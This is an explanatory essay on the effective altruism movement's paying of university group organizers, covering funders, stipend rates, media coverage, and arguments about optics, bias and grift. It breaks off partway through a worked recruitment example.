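# The debate over paying student organizers of effective altruism and AI safety groups

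## Who paid student organizers, and how much

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and carry out the ways of doing the most good with given resources. It took shape in and around Oxford in the early 2010s, and most outsiders first knew it for comparing how much charities that fight global poverty achieve per pound. Its members also work on farm animal welfare, pandemics and AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Many accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, for example by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority.

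The movement recruits heavily at universities. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports local groups, put the number of university groups worldwide at over 150 in a 2023 job advertisement, *University Group Coordinator*. A typical group runs a reading course for newcomers, often called a fellowship, and then steers those who stay interested towards retreats and conferences. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee (2023), a former president of the Columbia University group, gave a deliberately exaggerated sketch of its course: the early weeks covered charity and animals, the middle weeks covered extinction, longtermism and AI, and the last week covered which events to go to next.

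Organizers, usually students, run university groups. People in the movement call this work community building, which means recruiting people to effective altruism or a related cause and keeping them involved. Funders have given organizers stipends for the time they spend on the group and, separately, money for group expenses (food, books, rooms and retreats). Most of the argument over whether funders should pay organizers has taken place on the EA Forum, a public website.

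### Why funders valued student groups

The case for spending on groups rested largely on how people already doing the work said they had become involved. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, surveyed 217 people whose careers it expected to be unusually valuable from a longtermist point of view. CEA's *A huge opportunity for impact* reported in December 2021 that these people had, on average, first encountered the movement's ideas at college age. When asked what had helped them most, they named local groups most often, and most of those were university groups. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the impact that the survey's scoring assigned to all groups.

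Bergal and Zabel, the Open Philanthropy staff who announced its programme for organizers in August 2022, later wrote that respondents gave EA groups 6 to 7 percent of the credit they assigned to all sources connected with the movement, and that two thirds to three quarters of this share went to student groups. This much lower figure is compatible with the earlier finding, since a group can appear on many people's lists and still receive a small part of the credit on each. Both findings depend on the memories of people Open Philanthropy had picked out as successes, so they don't show how many students came to a meeting and were put off.

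CEA also tried to estimate the work's value in dollars. It assumed that a good full-time organizer helps ten people a year into high-impact careers, and that each of them then creates an extra $2 million of value a year for 40 years. At a discount rate of 20 percent, that is worth about $10 million per person today, or roughly five years' value, and somewhat less if it starts late. CEA arrived at around $80 million for the ten, but added that the true number was lower because some of them would have found such careers anyway. The result depends almost entirely on the $2 million figure, which came from a rough estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Even so, a funder with figures this large in mind will see a student's wages as a minor expense.

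Groups needed a simpler yardstick, and many counted "highly engaged EAs" (HEAs), people whose major decisions are shaped by effective altruism.

### The boom, and the collapse of FTX

In 2013 CEA worked out of a basement room in an estate agent's and offered starting salaries of £15,000. By early 2022 the movement's prospective donors were worth tens of billions of dollars. Moskovitz and Tuna, who had been involved for years, had about $14 billion as of 2020. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a newer donor. Estimates in early 2022 put his fortune at $24 billion, and he intended to give nearly all of it away. His FTX Future Fund aimed to grant between $100 million and $1 billion that year.

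Nathan Young, in *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (March 2022), recalled living on about $12,000 a year after university and found it surreal to now be able to apply for five times as much. Young saw little evidence that the big funds had lowered their standards, but thought it had become easier over the past year for an ordinary member to get $10,000. One commenter worried that entry-level jobs in the movement paid as much as other charities paid their chief executives.

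The best-known criticism followed on 12 April 2022, before Open Philanthropy's fellowship for organizers existed. In *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, Rosenfeld (2022) warned about how the spending looked from outside and how it affected the way members form and correct their beliefs. Rosenfeld mentioned that organizations would pay a student to build a longtermist group, but gave at least as much space to transatlantic flights, weekly restaurant dinners and all-expenses-paid retreats.

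FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and a year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The movement lost its second major source of money and much of its reputation. Student stipends survived because the main programme by then had a different source of money. According to Bergal and Zabel, it was funded from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget.

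### Who paid before the fellowship

Paid organizing began before the boom. Organizers had all been volunteers until CEA's Community Building Grants, which date from 2018 or earlier, began paying part-time and full-time organizers of city, national and university groups. In May 2021, CEA said the programme covered only 16 groups and had been closed to most new applicants since August 2020. CEA then narrowed it to a few cities and countries and a list of "focus universities", chosen mainly for their record of producing highly influential graduates such as Nobel laureates and politicians. Organizers elsewhere could apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund, a separate grantmaker that had not previously paid local organizers. CEA continued to cover basic expenses for groups everywhere.

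Paid organizers soon became normal at CEA's focus universities. In November 2021, CEA reported that 13 of the 17 had funding for a part-time or full-time organizer that school year, up from 6 the year before.

A month later CEA replaced the university grants with the more ambitious Campus Specialist programme. CEA would employ each specialist for at least two years to build a "Campus Centre" with an office and full-time staff. Someone with no work experience would start at $66,900 to $80,000 in the United States, depending on location, or £42,200 to £46,300 in Britain. Students who had not yet graduated could take paid part-time internships. CEA told recruits that they could be managing a multi-million-dollar budget within three years.

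CEA discontinued the programme in mid-2022, less than a year after it began. It explained that it had tried to serve too many kinds of group at once while demand for basic support at focus universities had more than tripled. In CEA's own survey, full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford had rated its help at 4.2 out of 7 on average, and help from others at 5.1. CEA referred organizers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy and said its view of the work's value had not changed.

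In August the EA Infrastructure Fund also stopped funding nearly all university groups. It was short of staff and thought decisions about student organizers were important enough to need a funder with time for strategy. It acknowledged that if one funder made more of the decisions, mistakes would be more likely to run in the same direction. CEA still paid for expenses, but students who wanted a stipend now had, for most purposes, only one funder to apply to.

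### What the fellowship offered

Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship, also called the University Group Organizer Fellowship, opened in mid-2022. It was broader than CEA's programme. Organizers at any university in any country could apply, whether or not they were students, and their groups did not have to be about effective altruism. Bergal and Zabel listed longtermism, the reduction of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), rationality, AI safety and forecasting as other possible subjects. The fellowship offered no mentoring or retreats of its own. A companion scheme, the Century Fellowship, offered over $100,000 a year for two years to a few especially promising people at the start of their careers, and its intended recipients included some full-time organizers.

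Open Philanthropy generally paid each fellow a lump-sum grant based on the weekly hours they expected to work. Fellows were not employees or contractors. Most grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less. Fellows could spend up to a tenth of their time studying their group's subject, such as by reading machine learning papers. Open Philanthropy also funded group expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year, and a group could request this money without requesting a stipend.

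By early August 2022, Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly, or 60 percent. The same month, the EA Infrastructure Fund put Open Philanthropy's acceptance rate at about 68 percent and its own rate for university groups at just under 85 percent. The two figures for Open Philanthropy may cover different dates or different sets of applicants. By either figure, Open Philanthropy, the newer funder, accepted a smaller share of applicants than the Infrastructure Fund did.

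By April 2024 Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.9 million to fellows, a small amount for a foundation with billions to give. Its list of places has more than a hundred entries, some of them duplicates, from Harvard and Oxford to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. The average is roughly $50,000 a place over nearly two years, but the published total does not separate stipends from other costs, and the money was surely not spread evenly.

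### What an organizer earned

The published rates caused much confusion because Open Philanthropy for a long time quoted them as annual full-time salaries, though hardly any student worked full-time. In May 2024 it offered undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 a year in the United States and £31,800 to £47,800 in Britain, "pro-rated for part-time organizers". The ranges for people who were not undergraduates were $60,000 to $95,000 in the United States and £35,800 to £55,900 in Britain. Full-time fellows in the United States received another $14,050 for health insurance and the tax on it.

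The British undergraduate range was for a full-time year, which is about 2,000 hours by the usual American convention, so it works out to between £15.90 and £23.90 an hour. One EA Forum commenter, noting a remark that most fellows work 15 hours a week or less, asked whether students were really getting about £50 an hour. The commenter probably divided the middle of the range, £39,800, by 780 hours (15 hours a week for 52 weeks), which gives £51. Open Philanthropy's staff had met the same misunderstanding in 2022, when they told questioners that they did not expect undergraduates to organize for 40 hours a week and promised to make the page clearer.

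Later in 2024, Open Philanthropy quoted hourly rates. In the United States, it paid undergraduates $21 to $27 an hour and other part-time organizers $25 to $32. In Britain, the rates were £15 to £19 and £18 to £23. A reader quoted these as the current rates on 13 December 2024. The table converts the undergraduate rates to a common basis, counting 2,000 hours as a full-time year. The last column assumes a student who organizes 15 hours a week for 30 weeks of term.

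| Undergraduate rate | As published | Per hour | 450 hours of organizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, May 2024 | $45,000–$80,000 a year, full-time | $22.50–$40 | $10,100–$18,000 |
| UK, May 2024 | £31,800–£47,800 a year, full-time | £16–£24 | £7,200–£10,800 |
| US, December 2024 | $21–$27 an hour | $21–$27 | $9,450–$12,150 |
| UK, December 2024 | £15–£19 an hour | £15–£19 | £6,750–£8,550 |

By this calculation, the lowest pay barely changed between the two dates, while the highest fell by about a third in the United States and a fifth in Britain. The stipend was never the £50 an hour that alarmed the commenter, but its rate was about equal to or above the pay in a British graduate's first job with a large employer (around £30,000 a year). Students in most other campus groups do this kind of work unpaid.

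The hourly rates were available to new undergraduate applicants for only a few more weeks. Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that the foundation would stop offering them stipends at the end of the year. The rest of the programme closed on 22 July 2025, according to *University Group Funding* by Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called.

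### Main posts and decisions

- **May 2021:** CEA narrows its grants, and the EA Infrastructure Fund starts paying organizers elsewhere.
- **December 2021:** CEA announces salaried Campus Specialists and paid student internships.
- **March 2022:** Young posts about anxiety over the new money.
- **12 April 2022:** Rosenfeld criticizes free spending.
- **Mid-2022:** Open Philanthropy opens its fellowship, and CEA ends its paid university programmes.
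- **August 2022:** Bergal and Zabel explain the fellowship, and the EA Infrastructure Fund leaves the field to it.
- **November 2022:** FTX collapses.
- **4 August 2023:** Banerjee calls the pay at Columbia "outrageous".
- **10 December 2024:** Rose announces the end of undergraduate stipends and the return of EA group funding to CEA.
- **22 July 2025:** Open Philanthropy closes the programme and passes most AI safety groups to Kairos, an organization that supports them.

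## How paying organizers looks to other students and the public

The first half of Rosenfeld's April 2022 post was about optics, or how a practice looks to outsiders. Most of the examples were perks, but the argument also applies to stipends, arguably with more force, because a stipend is money the organizer keeps.

### Rosenfeld's argument

Rosenfeld started from questions people had asked in the previous few months. Several asked whether transatlantic flights to a conference were really a good use of the movement's money. Others asked whether effective altruists seriously believed that the best use of money was to send privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend. By then Rosenfeld was answering such questions more often than the standard objections, such as whether anyone can compare charities.

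Many of the people asking had concluded that the spending was self-serving as well as wasteful, a serious charge against a movement that asks people to think hard about where each pound goes. Some were committed group members, and one was a sympathetic student who might otherwise have been more involved. If people like that stay away, the group suffers bad publicity and also loses the recruits who care most about thrift, leaving it with those who don't mind the spending.

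Rosenfeld worried most about people who arrive through global health or animal welfare. They learn that about $5,000 can save a life, then hear that the movement has more money than it can spend well, even though people still die of malaria. Julia Wise replied that money for the charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, was also growing fast. The year before, GiveWell had more to give than the charities meeting its standard could use. This reply is reasonable, but newcomers may leave before they hear it.

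The last part of the argument borrows the unilateralist's curse from the study of existential risk. When several people can each decide alone to take an action that affects them all, it happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic person effectively decides for everyone. Rosenfeld saw something similar among funders. Most may think carefully about how a grant will look, but a single misstep can produce headlines that people remember for years. As a hypothetical example, if 20 funders each have an independent 5 percent chance of making an embarrassing grant in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

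Rosenfeld was not claiming that the movement spent its money badly. He thought most of the programmes were probably worth the cost and should continue, and he offered his remedies without much confidence:

- Groups could publish rough cost-benefit analyses of their retreats, socials and book giveaways.
- Funders could agree on common policies with optics in mind.
- Members could put more emphasis on giving, and book cheaper hotels and earlier flights.
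- Groups could stop advertising that people with money want to pay students to do something, and explain instead why the work matters and why cost shouldn't deter anyone from doing it.

Trevor Levin, an organizer at Harvard, thought the advice about advertising was the most clearly correct and practical of these. It suits stipends that replace wages from a campus job. A student who needs such a job can't easily give a group 15 hours a week without pay, and few people would find it sinister for a foundation to cover the lost wages. That explanation becomes less convincing as the stipend rises above what the job would have paid.

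One commenter proposed replacing personal perks with altruistic ones, such as a $10 donation to charity for each student who attends. The commenter's own first event offered both a donation and free wine. The commenter came for the donation and was still involved years later, but a friend who came for the wine was not. Another commenter, Linch, thought that similarly offering speakers a donation in place of a fee would feel fake to people who cared about real effects, since the money would go from one part of the movement to another either way.

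Nobody in this exchange had much to say about whether groups should stop paying organizers altogether.

### Frugality as a signal of sincerity

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggested in reply to Rosenfeld that the movement had used frugality as a hard-to-fake signal of altruism, and that the signal no longer worked. Someone who mainly wants money has little reason to live cheaply and give the rest away, so a person who does so is probably sincere. Once a movement pays well, sincere people and opportunists can behave alike, and an observer has trouble telling them apart.

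Zachary Brown argued that when a community claims to be altruistic, outsiders can reasonably look for acts that selfish motives would not explain equally well, which in practice means visible sacrifice. He suggested giving more prominence to people who had made great sacrifices, perhaps by choosing someone who had once carried out an effective hunger strike as the next conference's main speaker.

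A volunteer who spends 15 hours a week on a group gives other students a reason to think the cause matters to at least one person. A paid organizer may have the same motives and work the same hours, but other students will probably see the pay as another possible explanation. Some insiders reacted this way too. One commenter admitted to trusting the typical new community builder less than the earlier ones, who had worked long hours for no money and little recognition. Manuel Allgaier, who directed the movement's German organization, answered that the work was still hard and paid less than he and his peers could earn elsewhere.

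Todd wasn't sure that losing frugality as a signal was entirely bad. Frugal groups had refused to pay for a bigger table at a student fair even when it would have brought more sign-ups, and frugal norms had put off people who had dependents or wanted a normal middle-class life. He suggested replacing the old signal with others, such as focusing intensely on the top priority, "nerding out" about doing good, taking on ambitious projects that might well fail, and giving away 10 percent of one's income. He acknowledged that it is difficult to find signals that are both hard to fake and easy to explain. Of these, only the 10 percent pledge clearly meets both criteria, and most undergraduates have little income to pledge.

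When Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, first got involved in the movement, it bothered him that people hesitated to spend money on retreats, student groups and pay, even though the cost-benefit analysis seemed to strongly favour it. He took this as a sign that many of them were acting the way they thought an altruistic person should, without working out what such a person would actually do. More spending would have made him more convinced that the movement was serious. He had no strong view on whether his reaction was more common than the opposite one.

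When Ben West was hiring, some candidates asked him why people who cared about impact were offering so much, but many more asked why the salary wasn't above market rates if the work was so important.

These reactions are compatible because the people having them want to know different things. Hubinger had already accepted that the problems were enormous and was checking whether other members believed their own numbers. Penny-pinching looks insincere to someone in that position. A student who has just picked up a leaflet hasn't accepted any of this and is more likely to wonder what the organizer gets out of organizing. West's candidates were closer to Hubinger than to this student, since they had already decided they might want a job there. Most people put off by high salaries would not have applied, just as people who liked the spending had no reason to complain to Rosenfeld.

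A university group meets far more people who have been handed a leaflet than people like Hubinger, so the suspicious reaction is probably more common on campus, at least among students who know that the organizer has a stipend. Many wouldn't know, because a stipend is much less visible than a free dinner.

### The evidence in 2022

One of Rosenfeld's readers objected that the case rested entirely on anecdotes. The claim that "many" members were uncomfortable relied on two blog posts and some mixed comments, and the remarks about flights and Airbnbs came from an unknown number of unnamed people. The reader thought anecdotes were better than nothing but asked for a proper survey. The reader suggested that without one, raising these worries might itself do harm by making a few casual comments look like a consensus or making newcomers feel guilty about having accepted free food.

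Levin reported feedback from the spring retreat that Harvard's group had just held. He had been slightly concerned that the spending would bother people, so he asked on the anonymous feedback form how uncomfortable it had made them, on a scale of 1 to 10. All 18 people who filled in the form answered the question. The mean was 3.1, the median was 3 and the most common answer was 1, though one person answered 9.

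That 9 may have been a mistake. The person who gave it also praised the arrangements, suggested adding daily rapid tests (which would have cost more), and gave another 9 when asked whether the retreat had made them want to be part of the movement. A commenter wondered whether the respondent had read the scale backwards, and Levin thought this was possibly more likely than not. If so, they meant to answer 2, and the mean falls to about 2.7. None of the 18 mentioned money when asked what they thought of the retreat or what to improve.

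Levin concluded that the spending had not alienated the people at the retreat, and his survey results support this. He also pointed out that everyone in the sample had accepted an all-expenses-paid trip. Rosenfeld worried about students who would see the offer and decide the group was not for them, and the survey would have missed those students because they would not have been at the retreat. Levin also asked only about the cost of the retreat, not about anyone's pay, and a student can enjoy a free weekend but still think it odd that the person who invited them is paid to do it.

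The anecdotes on the other side did describe people who had felt put off. One commenter described a party where the movement had paid for hundreds of pounds' worth of food that mostly went to waste, and thought that seeing this early on would have made them much less likely to stay. A second had felt the same at what sounded like an identical party, where a guest remarked that the spending alienated young members from less privileged backgrounds. A third replied that attracting the right people was worth so much that a few hundred pounds spent on food hardly mattered. A fourth, who also prioritized longtermist causes, agreed with the substance but said that reading the reply had made them fairly uncomfortable.

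An organizer who had started a group at the University of Illinois that term wrote that much of the job was assuring people that there was nothing suspicious about having so much money. His members thought the retreats they heard about were decadent. But nobody would have come to meetings there without free food, and he thought the worries about spending were overrated.

### The *Washington Post* story

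In July 2023, 15 months after Rosenfeld warned about headlines, the *Washington Post* published Nitasha Tiku's story "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". The story, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, described AI safety clubs on about 20 American and European campuses, many of them led by students on Open Philanthropy's fellowship. Tiku wrote that the fellowship offered "a hefty direct deposit". By her account, an undergraduate leader could get up to $80,000 a year plus $14,500 towards health insurance, and the group's expenses could reach $100,000 a year. Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing talent to fight rogue AI.

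Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy responded the next day in an EA Forum thread begun by Lizka (2023), *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. He accepted the half billion as an accurate total for eight years, if one counts the foundation's spending on effective altruism and existential risk as roughly AI spending. Under 5 percent of it had gone to student activities such as groups and courses, which makes less than $25 million. The $80,000 was a prorated maximum. A student who took a gap year to organize full-time in an expensive city might get that much, but most organizers received far less. Nearly all groups also had budgets well below $100,000. As a typical example, Gertler gave one American group's costs:

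| Item | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Food at events | $2,800 |
| Books and other reading | $1,500 |
| Digital services such as Zoom | $200 |
| Annual retreat | $3,000 |
| Total | $7,500 |

The maximums in Tiku's story add up to $194,500 for one student and one club. A student who organized for 15 hours a week in term time, even at the top rate, would have earned about $18,000. Adding a typical group budget brings the total to $25,500, roughly an eighth of the maximum. Tiku wrote "as much as" and "up to", so her figures were not false, but few readers would have guessed how far below the maximum most students were, and few would ever see a correction on the EA Forum.

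Rosenfeld's prediction came partly true. A national newspaper reported the pay and presented it as a sign of what wealthy donors would do to recruit students. The largest and most established funder had published a full-time annual rate for part-time work, and the reporter quoted the top of the range. The unilateralist's curse doesn't explain this coverage, since it didn't result from a careless funder acting alone. A policy agreed among funders would not have prevented it, but the hourly rates that Open Philanthropy adopted later might have.

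The pay was also a small part of the story. The critics Tiku quoted, such as the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, were more concerned that talk of hypothetical catastrophes drew attention away from existing harms like racist algorithms. Tiku also mentioned the collapse of FTX, which must have hurt the movement's image far more than any stipend. Members of the movement disagreed about how hostile the story was. Nathan Young found the tone "pretty supportive". Jeff Kaufman rated it about 40 percent of the way from unsupportive to supportive, and thought it was mostly meant to promote controversy.

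Student journalists Scott and Wall-Feng had written about similar groups that spring in *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, a feature for the *Harvard Crimson*. They mentioned that Harvard's AI safety team received money from the movement's philanthropies, but the misgivings they heard from students were about ideas. One student complained that buying into a whole movement leads to "really wacky" answers. Another, Zazie Huml, cared about global health and had felt out of place in a group that seemed to work only on longtermism and AI. This is the kind of person Rosenfeld expected the movement to lose. Huml stayed, partly because of hearing that there would be resources for anyone who took the initiative, and went on to lead several global health projects in the group.

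### Coverage since 2023

Later stories about the movement's money have mostly covered people other than student organizers. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* was about Open Philanthropy paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on AI safety groups that fund online video creators, including the Future of Life Institute, which had paid for 30 projects. In both cases, as with the student clubs, the money gives critics a reason to doubt that the enthusiasm is spontaneous.

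Some critics make this charge against the movement as a whole. Fortune (2025) quoted Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI, including university labs, and concludes that they form a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told the magazine that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". Paying campus organizers makes Adelstein's view harder to defend, even if the organizers are sincere.

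By autumn 2026 the attacks were much louder and focused less on campuses. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that Trump administration officials were denouncing effective altruism by name as part of their case against regulating AI. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), published in the student-run *Stanford Review*, traced the movement's money and personal ties behind an open letter that called for slower AI development. Its targets were national nonprofits and their leaders, even though Stanford's own AI safety club had been the main example in the *Post*.

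Jacob Davis's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, is the article closest to Rosenfeld's original worry. Davis argued that the movement had become "a playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group. He cited the 2025 grants of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave nearly $490 million of roughly $840 million to work on long-term and existential risks and about $150 million to global health and development. He also pointed to the many conferences, think tanks and fellowships that such money supports. Rosenfeld had heard much the same complaint four years earlier about flights and a weekend in an Airbnb.

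Ending undergraduate stipends does little to address the objections of critics like Davis, which concern the source of the money and who benefits from it. Campus AI safety groups still receive outside funding. Kairos now offers them mentorship and money for activities through its *Pathfinder Fellowship*, and graduate students who run groups can still apply for a stipend.

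## Whether pay changes what organizers believe and whom they recruit

The second half of Rosenfeld's post discussed how money affects the people who take it. He worried mainly that it would bias sincere students. Other critics worried that pay would attract students who only wanted the money, or that organizers with recruitment targets would end up with members who agree too easily. These claims need different evidence, and the one about targets hardly depends on whether organizers are paid.

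### Whether pay biases sincere organizers

Rosenfeld reasoned that when being an effective altruist meant giving up money and social approval, those who stayed had probably thought hard about the arguments. By 2022, a student could have other reasons to join.

Rosenfeld imagined a first-year student who reads a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction to the movement, becomes curious, and learns that anyone who builds a longtermist group can get pay, flights to conferences and about as many resources as the group could use. No other student society offers as good a deal. Rosenfeld doubted that this student would spend much time looking for flaws in longtermism, or would turn down the offer if not quite sure. He had spoken to several organizers who weren't convinced of longtermism but pursued the funding anyway, and had heard people discuss, perhaps as a joke, whether to pretend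 to be effective altruists for a free trip.

Those anecdotes don't quite match the example, because the organizers Rosenfeld had met knew they weren't convinced, whereas the imagined student ends up believing. A commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee's 2023 post about Columbia, explained how that might happen. An organizer who thinks funders prefer AI safety emphasizes it more, feels uncomfortable promoting a view they don't hold, and gradually comes to believe it. The commenter compared this to a disease that develops slowly without the patient noticing. If many of the movement's full-time staff were once paid organizers, small biases like this could add up. The commenter wasn't sure whether groups should pay organizers at all, but preferred paying too little to paying too much.

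Rosenfeld also cited psychological research showing that financial incentives can alter moral judgements, and that people judge evidence against their views more harshly than evidence for them. Two experiments, which may not be the ones he had in mind, give some idea of how far such research supports the argument.

*Equity or equality?* (2014) examined whether people favour equal shares or unequal shares that have some justification. Participants preferred the rule that benefited them most and also judged it to be fairer and more moral. Their views changed within minutes as they learned which rule that was. But when the researchers removed the justification for unequal shares, participants stopped arguing for them strategically. Apparently, people needed a respectable argument for the position that served their interests. Longtermism has plenty of respectable arguments, so this finding offers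 little reassurance that pay won't influence organizers' beliefs.

A Carnegie Mellon experiment, described in *Study investigates when and why bribes buy influence* (2019), is more reassuring. Pairs of participants wrote jokes and submitted them to a judge, whom they could bribe. Bribes worked when the judge's payment depended on the judge's choice, but distorted judgement much less when it didn't. By their stated terms, Open Philanthropy's stipends resemble the payments that distorted judgement less. Bergal and Zabel were willing to fund groups that mainly cared about present-day causes such as global health, so an organizer did not have to be a longtermist to qualify.

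But an organizer may not see it that way. Michael Chen pointed out in reply to Rosenfeld that new EA groups of every kind could already get the perks in Rosenfeld's example, but he thought there were plenty of extra ones for longtermists, including career advice and project grants. A student who had helped restart a group at another university was certain they could get money from CEA by falsely claiming to prioritize AI safety, but wasn't willing to do it. One student's belief is poor evidence of CEA's actual policy, but organizers who believe that money depends on their opinions have the incentive whether or not they are right.

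These experiments make Rosenfeld's mechanism plausible but give little idea of how strong it would be in a student group. Laboratory participants have minutes to think about a one-off payment, while organizers have months in which to read objections. Those months also bring friendships, praise and further payments that all favour the same conclusion. A useful test would follow similar paid and unpaid organizers over a year or two and compare how their views changed, but nobody in these discussions had done that.

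### Relying on a few grantmakers

Biased organizers might do little harm if the grantmakers who set the incentives have good judgement. Rosenfeld found it plausible that they did, given their experience and research, but he thought people should notice if the movement's confidence in its views had come to depend on a few grantmakers. Longtermism worried him most because it had the most funding, the most complex philosophy, and the weakest feedback on whether its projects worked.

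One commenter was choosing between summer internships, one of which paid £11,000 more than the others, and found it hard not to let the money influence the decision. Another commenter, Larks, said the money should influence it, because prices carry information. Larks argued that higher pay is evidence that donors think the organization is important and that the organization values the applicant. A third commenter answered that in a market of altruists, pay is only as informative as the judgement of a few big grantmakers.

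That answer applied even more to student organizers once Open Philanthropy was almost the only source of stipends, since their pay reflected one foundation's opinion. Students who went where the funding was would end up in useful work if the foundation was right about what mattered, but many of the people in a position to notice if it was wrong were taking its money.

Rosenfeld expected such people to find it harder to publish criticism, because they benefit from the current arrangement and may feel hypocritical or disloyal if they attack it. Banerjee criticized the pay publicly only after resigning. Rosenfeld passed on a friend's suggestion that funders make it clear, where appropriate, that grants don't depend on agreement, and he wondered about encouraging more criticism of how the money was used. The friend's suggestion would be easy to follow, and the Carnegie Mellon result is a reason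 to expect it to help.

### Whether pay attracts people who only want the money

On 14 May 2022, a month after Rosenfeld's post, another EA Forum contributor argued that the biggest risk was grift, because the money would attract people who didn't share the movement's values and made no effort to think well. The contributor expected that if grifters took half of the funding, the movement would lose much more than half of its effectiveness. The argument drew on *Moral Mazes*, a book about corporate managers. It held that managers who care only about their own careers tend to rise faster than those who care about the organization. They prefer colleagues like themselves and keep bad news from their superiors. Honest people find such places unpleasant and leave, so unless someone intervenes, grifters end up running nearly everything.

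The evidence for this was thin. The contributor had heard second-hand remarks that anyone who said a few of the right words could get free things. One person with substantial funding had admitted that the case for their work was tenuous by the donors' own values. The contributor also recalled one organization that the movement had expelled.

The corporate model only partly fits student groups. Organizers manage few people and graduate within a few years, so they have little hierarchy to climb. But a distant funder learns about a group largely from its organizer, who can easily leave out bad news.

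Some readers thought the existing hurdles to funding were enough, since the large funders had turned down many committed people. Emrik, replying to Rosenfeld, thought that it would be hard to fake a project plan that funders would pay for, and that a funder who takes risks should accept a little cheating. A student group's plan is probably easier to fake, because most groups run much the same reading course and retreats.

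Zabel gave the funder's view in one part of the August announcement, which Bergal co-wrote. Zabel had no objection in principle to mercenary organizers because "we're funding work, not feelings". But motives mattered in practice because the results of organizing are hard to measure and the staff had limited time to check applicants. Zabel thought organizers who shared the funder's goals were more likely to do useful work when nobody was watching, and less likely to leave suddenly for a better offer or quietly use the group for something else.

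This is a reason to keep pay low, but Zabel had also heard many stories of low offers putting off or demotivating promising people, some of whom chose paths that looked less valuable to the foundation. Zabel hoped that extra staff would help the foundation avoid funding people who only pretended to share its goals. The announcement gave no figures on how many promising or insincere people a given rate would attract or put off.

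A former Columbia student who had become a donor raised the same problem after Banerjee's resignation, arguing that if a club pays its leaders well above the rate for a campus job, the positions attract more people who only want money. Companies can measure performance and dismiss people, but a student club can do very little of either. Another commenter replied that nobody advertised these stipends on a noticeboard, so someone who only wanted money would have to become heavily involved in the group, learn about the fellowship, apply and get through an interview. This reply is fair, but it was weaker by then because the *Washington Post* had printed the top rate a few weeks earlier.

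Paid organizers have been compared to university chaplains, whom universities pay to teach and mentor students. But one commenter pointed out that chaplains don't usually earn above-market salaries, and many in the United States first pay for a three-year graduate degree, so few people would become chaplains for the money.

### What Open Philanthropy looked for

Bergal, who wrote the part of the announcement about selection, considered four criteria most important:

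- being truth-seeking and open-minded
- understanding the group's subject well, or at least knowing where one's understanding is weak
- having enough social skill not to put people off
- genuinely caring about the group

Bergal considered ambition only "nice to have", along with friendliness and conscientiousness. Bergal thought ambitious organizers with a poor grasp of the ideas could be riskier than unambitious ones because they would misrepresent the ideas to more people. When a reader asked which quality existing organizers needed more of, Bergal chose truth-seeking over ambition and said the choice didn't feel close, largely because there had already been a big push towards ambition in EA groups.

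Bergal was less strict about truth-seeking and understanding if a group had another strong organizer who wanted the applicant there, if the applicant would mostly handle logistics, or if the university was far from the movement's centres. Bergal also acknowledged that the bar might be too high or too low.

Only the last of the four main criteria is about motives. The other three are more likely to exclude an enthusiast who has never thought about the objections than a clever opportunist who knows them all. This makes sense for someone who, like Bergal, worries most about organizers who spread bad versions of the ideas.

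### Whether recruitment targets favour people who agree easily

Bergal advised groups to aim for a small core of members who have good discussions, rather than put most of their effort into attracting more people. In May 2022, a critic whose university group had put them off argued on the EA Forum that many groups were making that mistake.

The critic described organizers who read from scripts when introducing the movement and recorded details of private conversations in a contact database without asking. Many of them didn't seem to realize that other students would find this creepy. One admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new student into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves.

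The critic thought much of this came from counting highly engaged EAs (HEAs). The people who set the movement's strategy pictured a larger movement that was also good at reasoning, but a second-year student who hears about this strategy is likely to take away only that success means more HEAs by the end of the year. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. HEAs are much easier to count than the students who left after one talk and told their friends that the group was a cult.

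The critic illustrated the problem with two imaginary newcomers. Alice has met communists, crypto enthusiasts and many other people with surprising arguments, and she disputes the assumptions in the first session. The facilitators thank her and move on without answering her, so she is unimpressed. Bob feels aimless and would like someone to tell him what to do with his life. The arguments amaze him, and he wants them to be true. An organizer who is trying to produce highly engaged effective altruists (HEAs) will probably spend the next hour with Bob.

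Suppose 50 Alices and 50 Bobs come to the first meeting, and 10 percent of the Alices and 30 percent of the Bobs join. The group gets 5 Alices and 15 Bobs, so a quarter of its members are Alices. If these members find the next year's newcomers among people like themselves, 25 of the next 100 will be Alices. At the same joining rates, Alices will be 10 percent of the new members. The table shows how the result changes if the group meets some or all of its newcomers at a freshers' fair, where half the students are still Alices.

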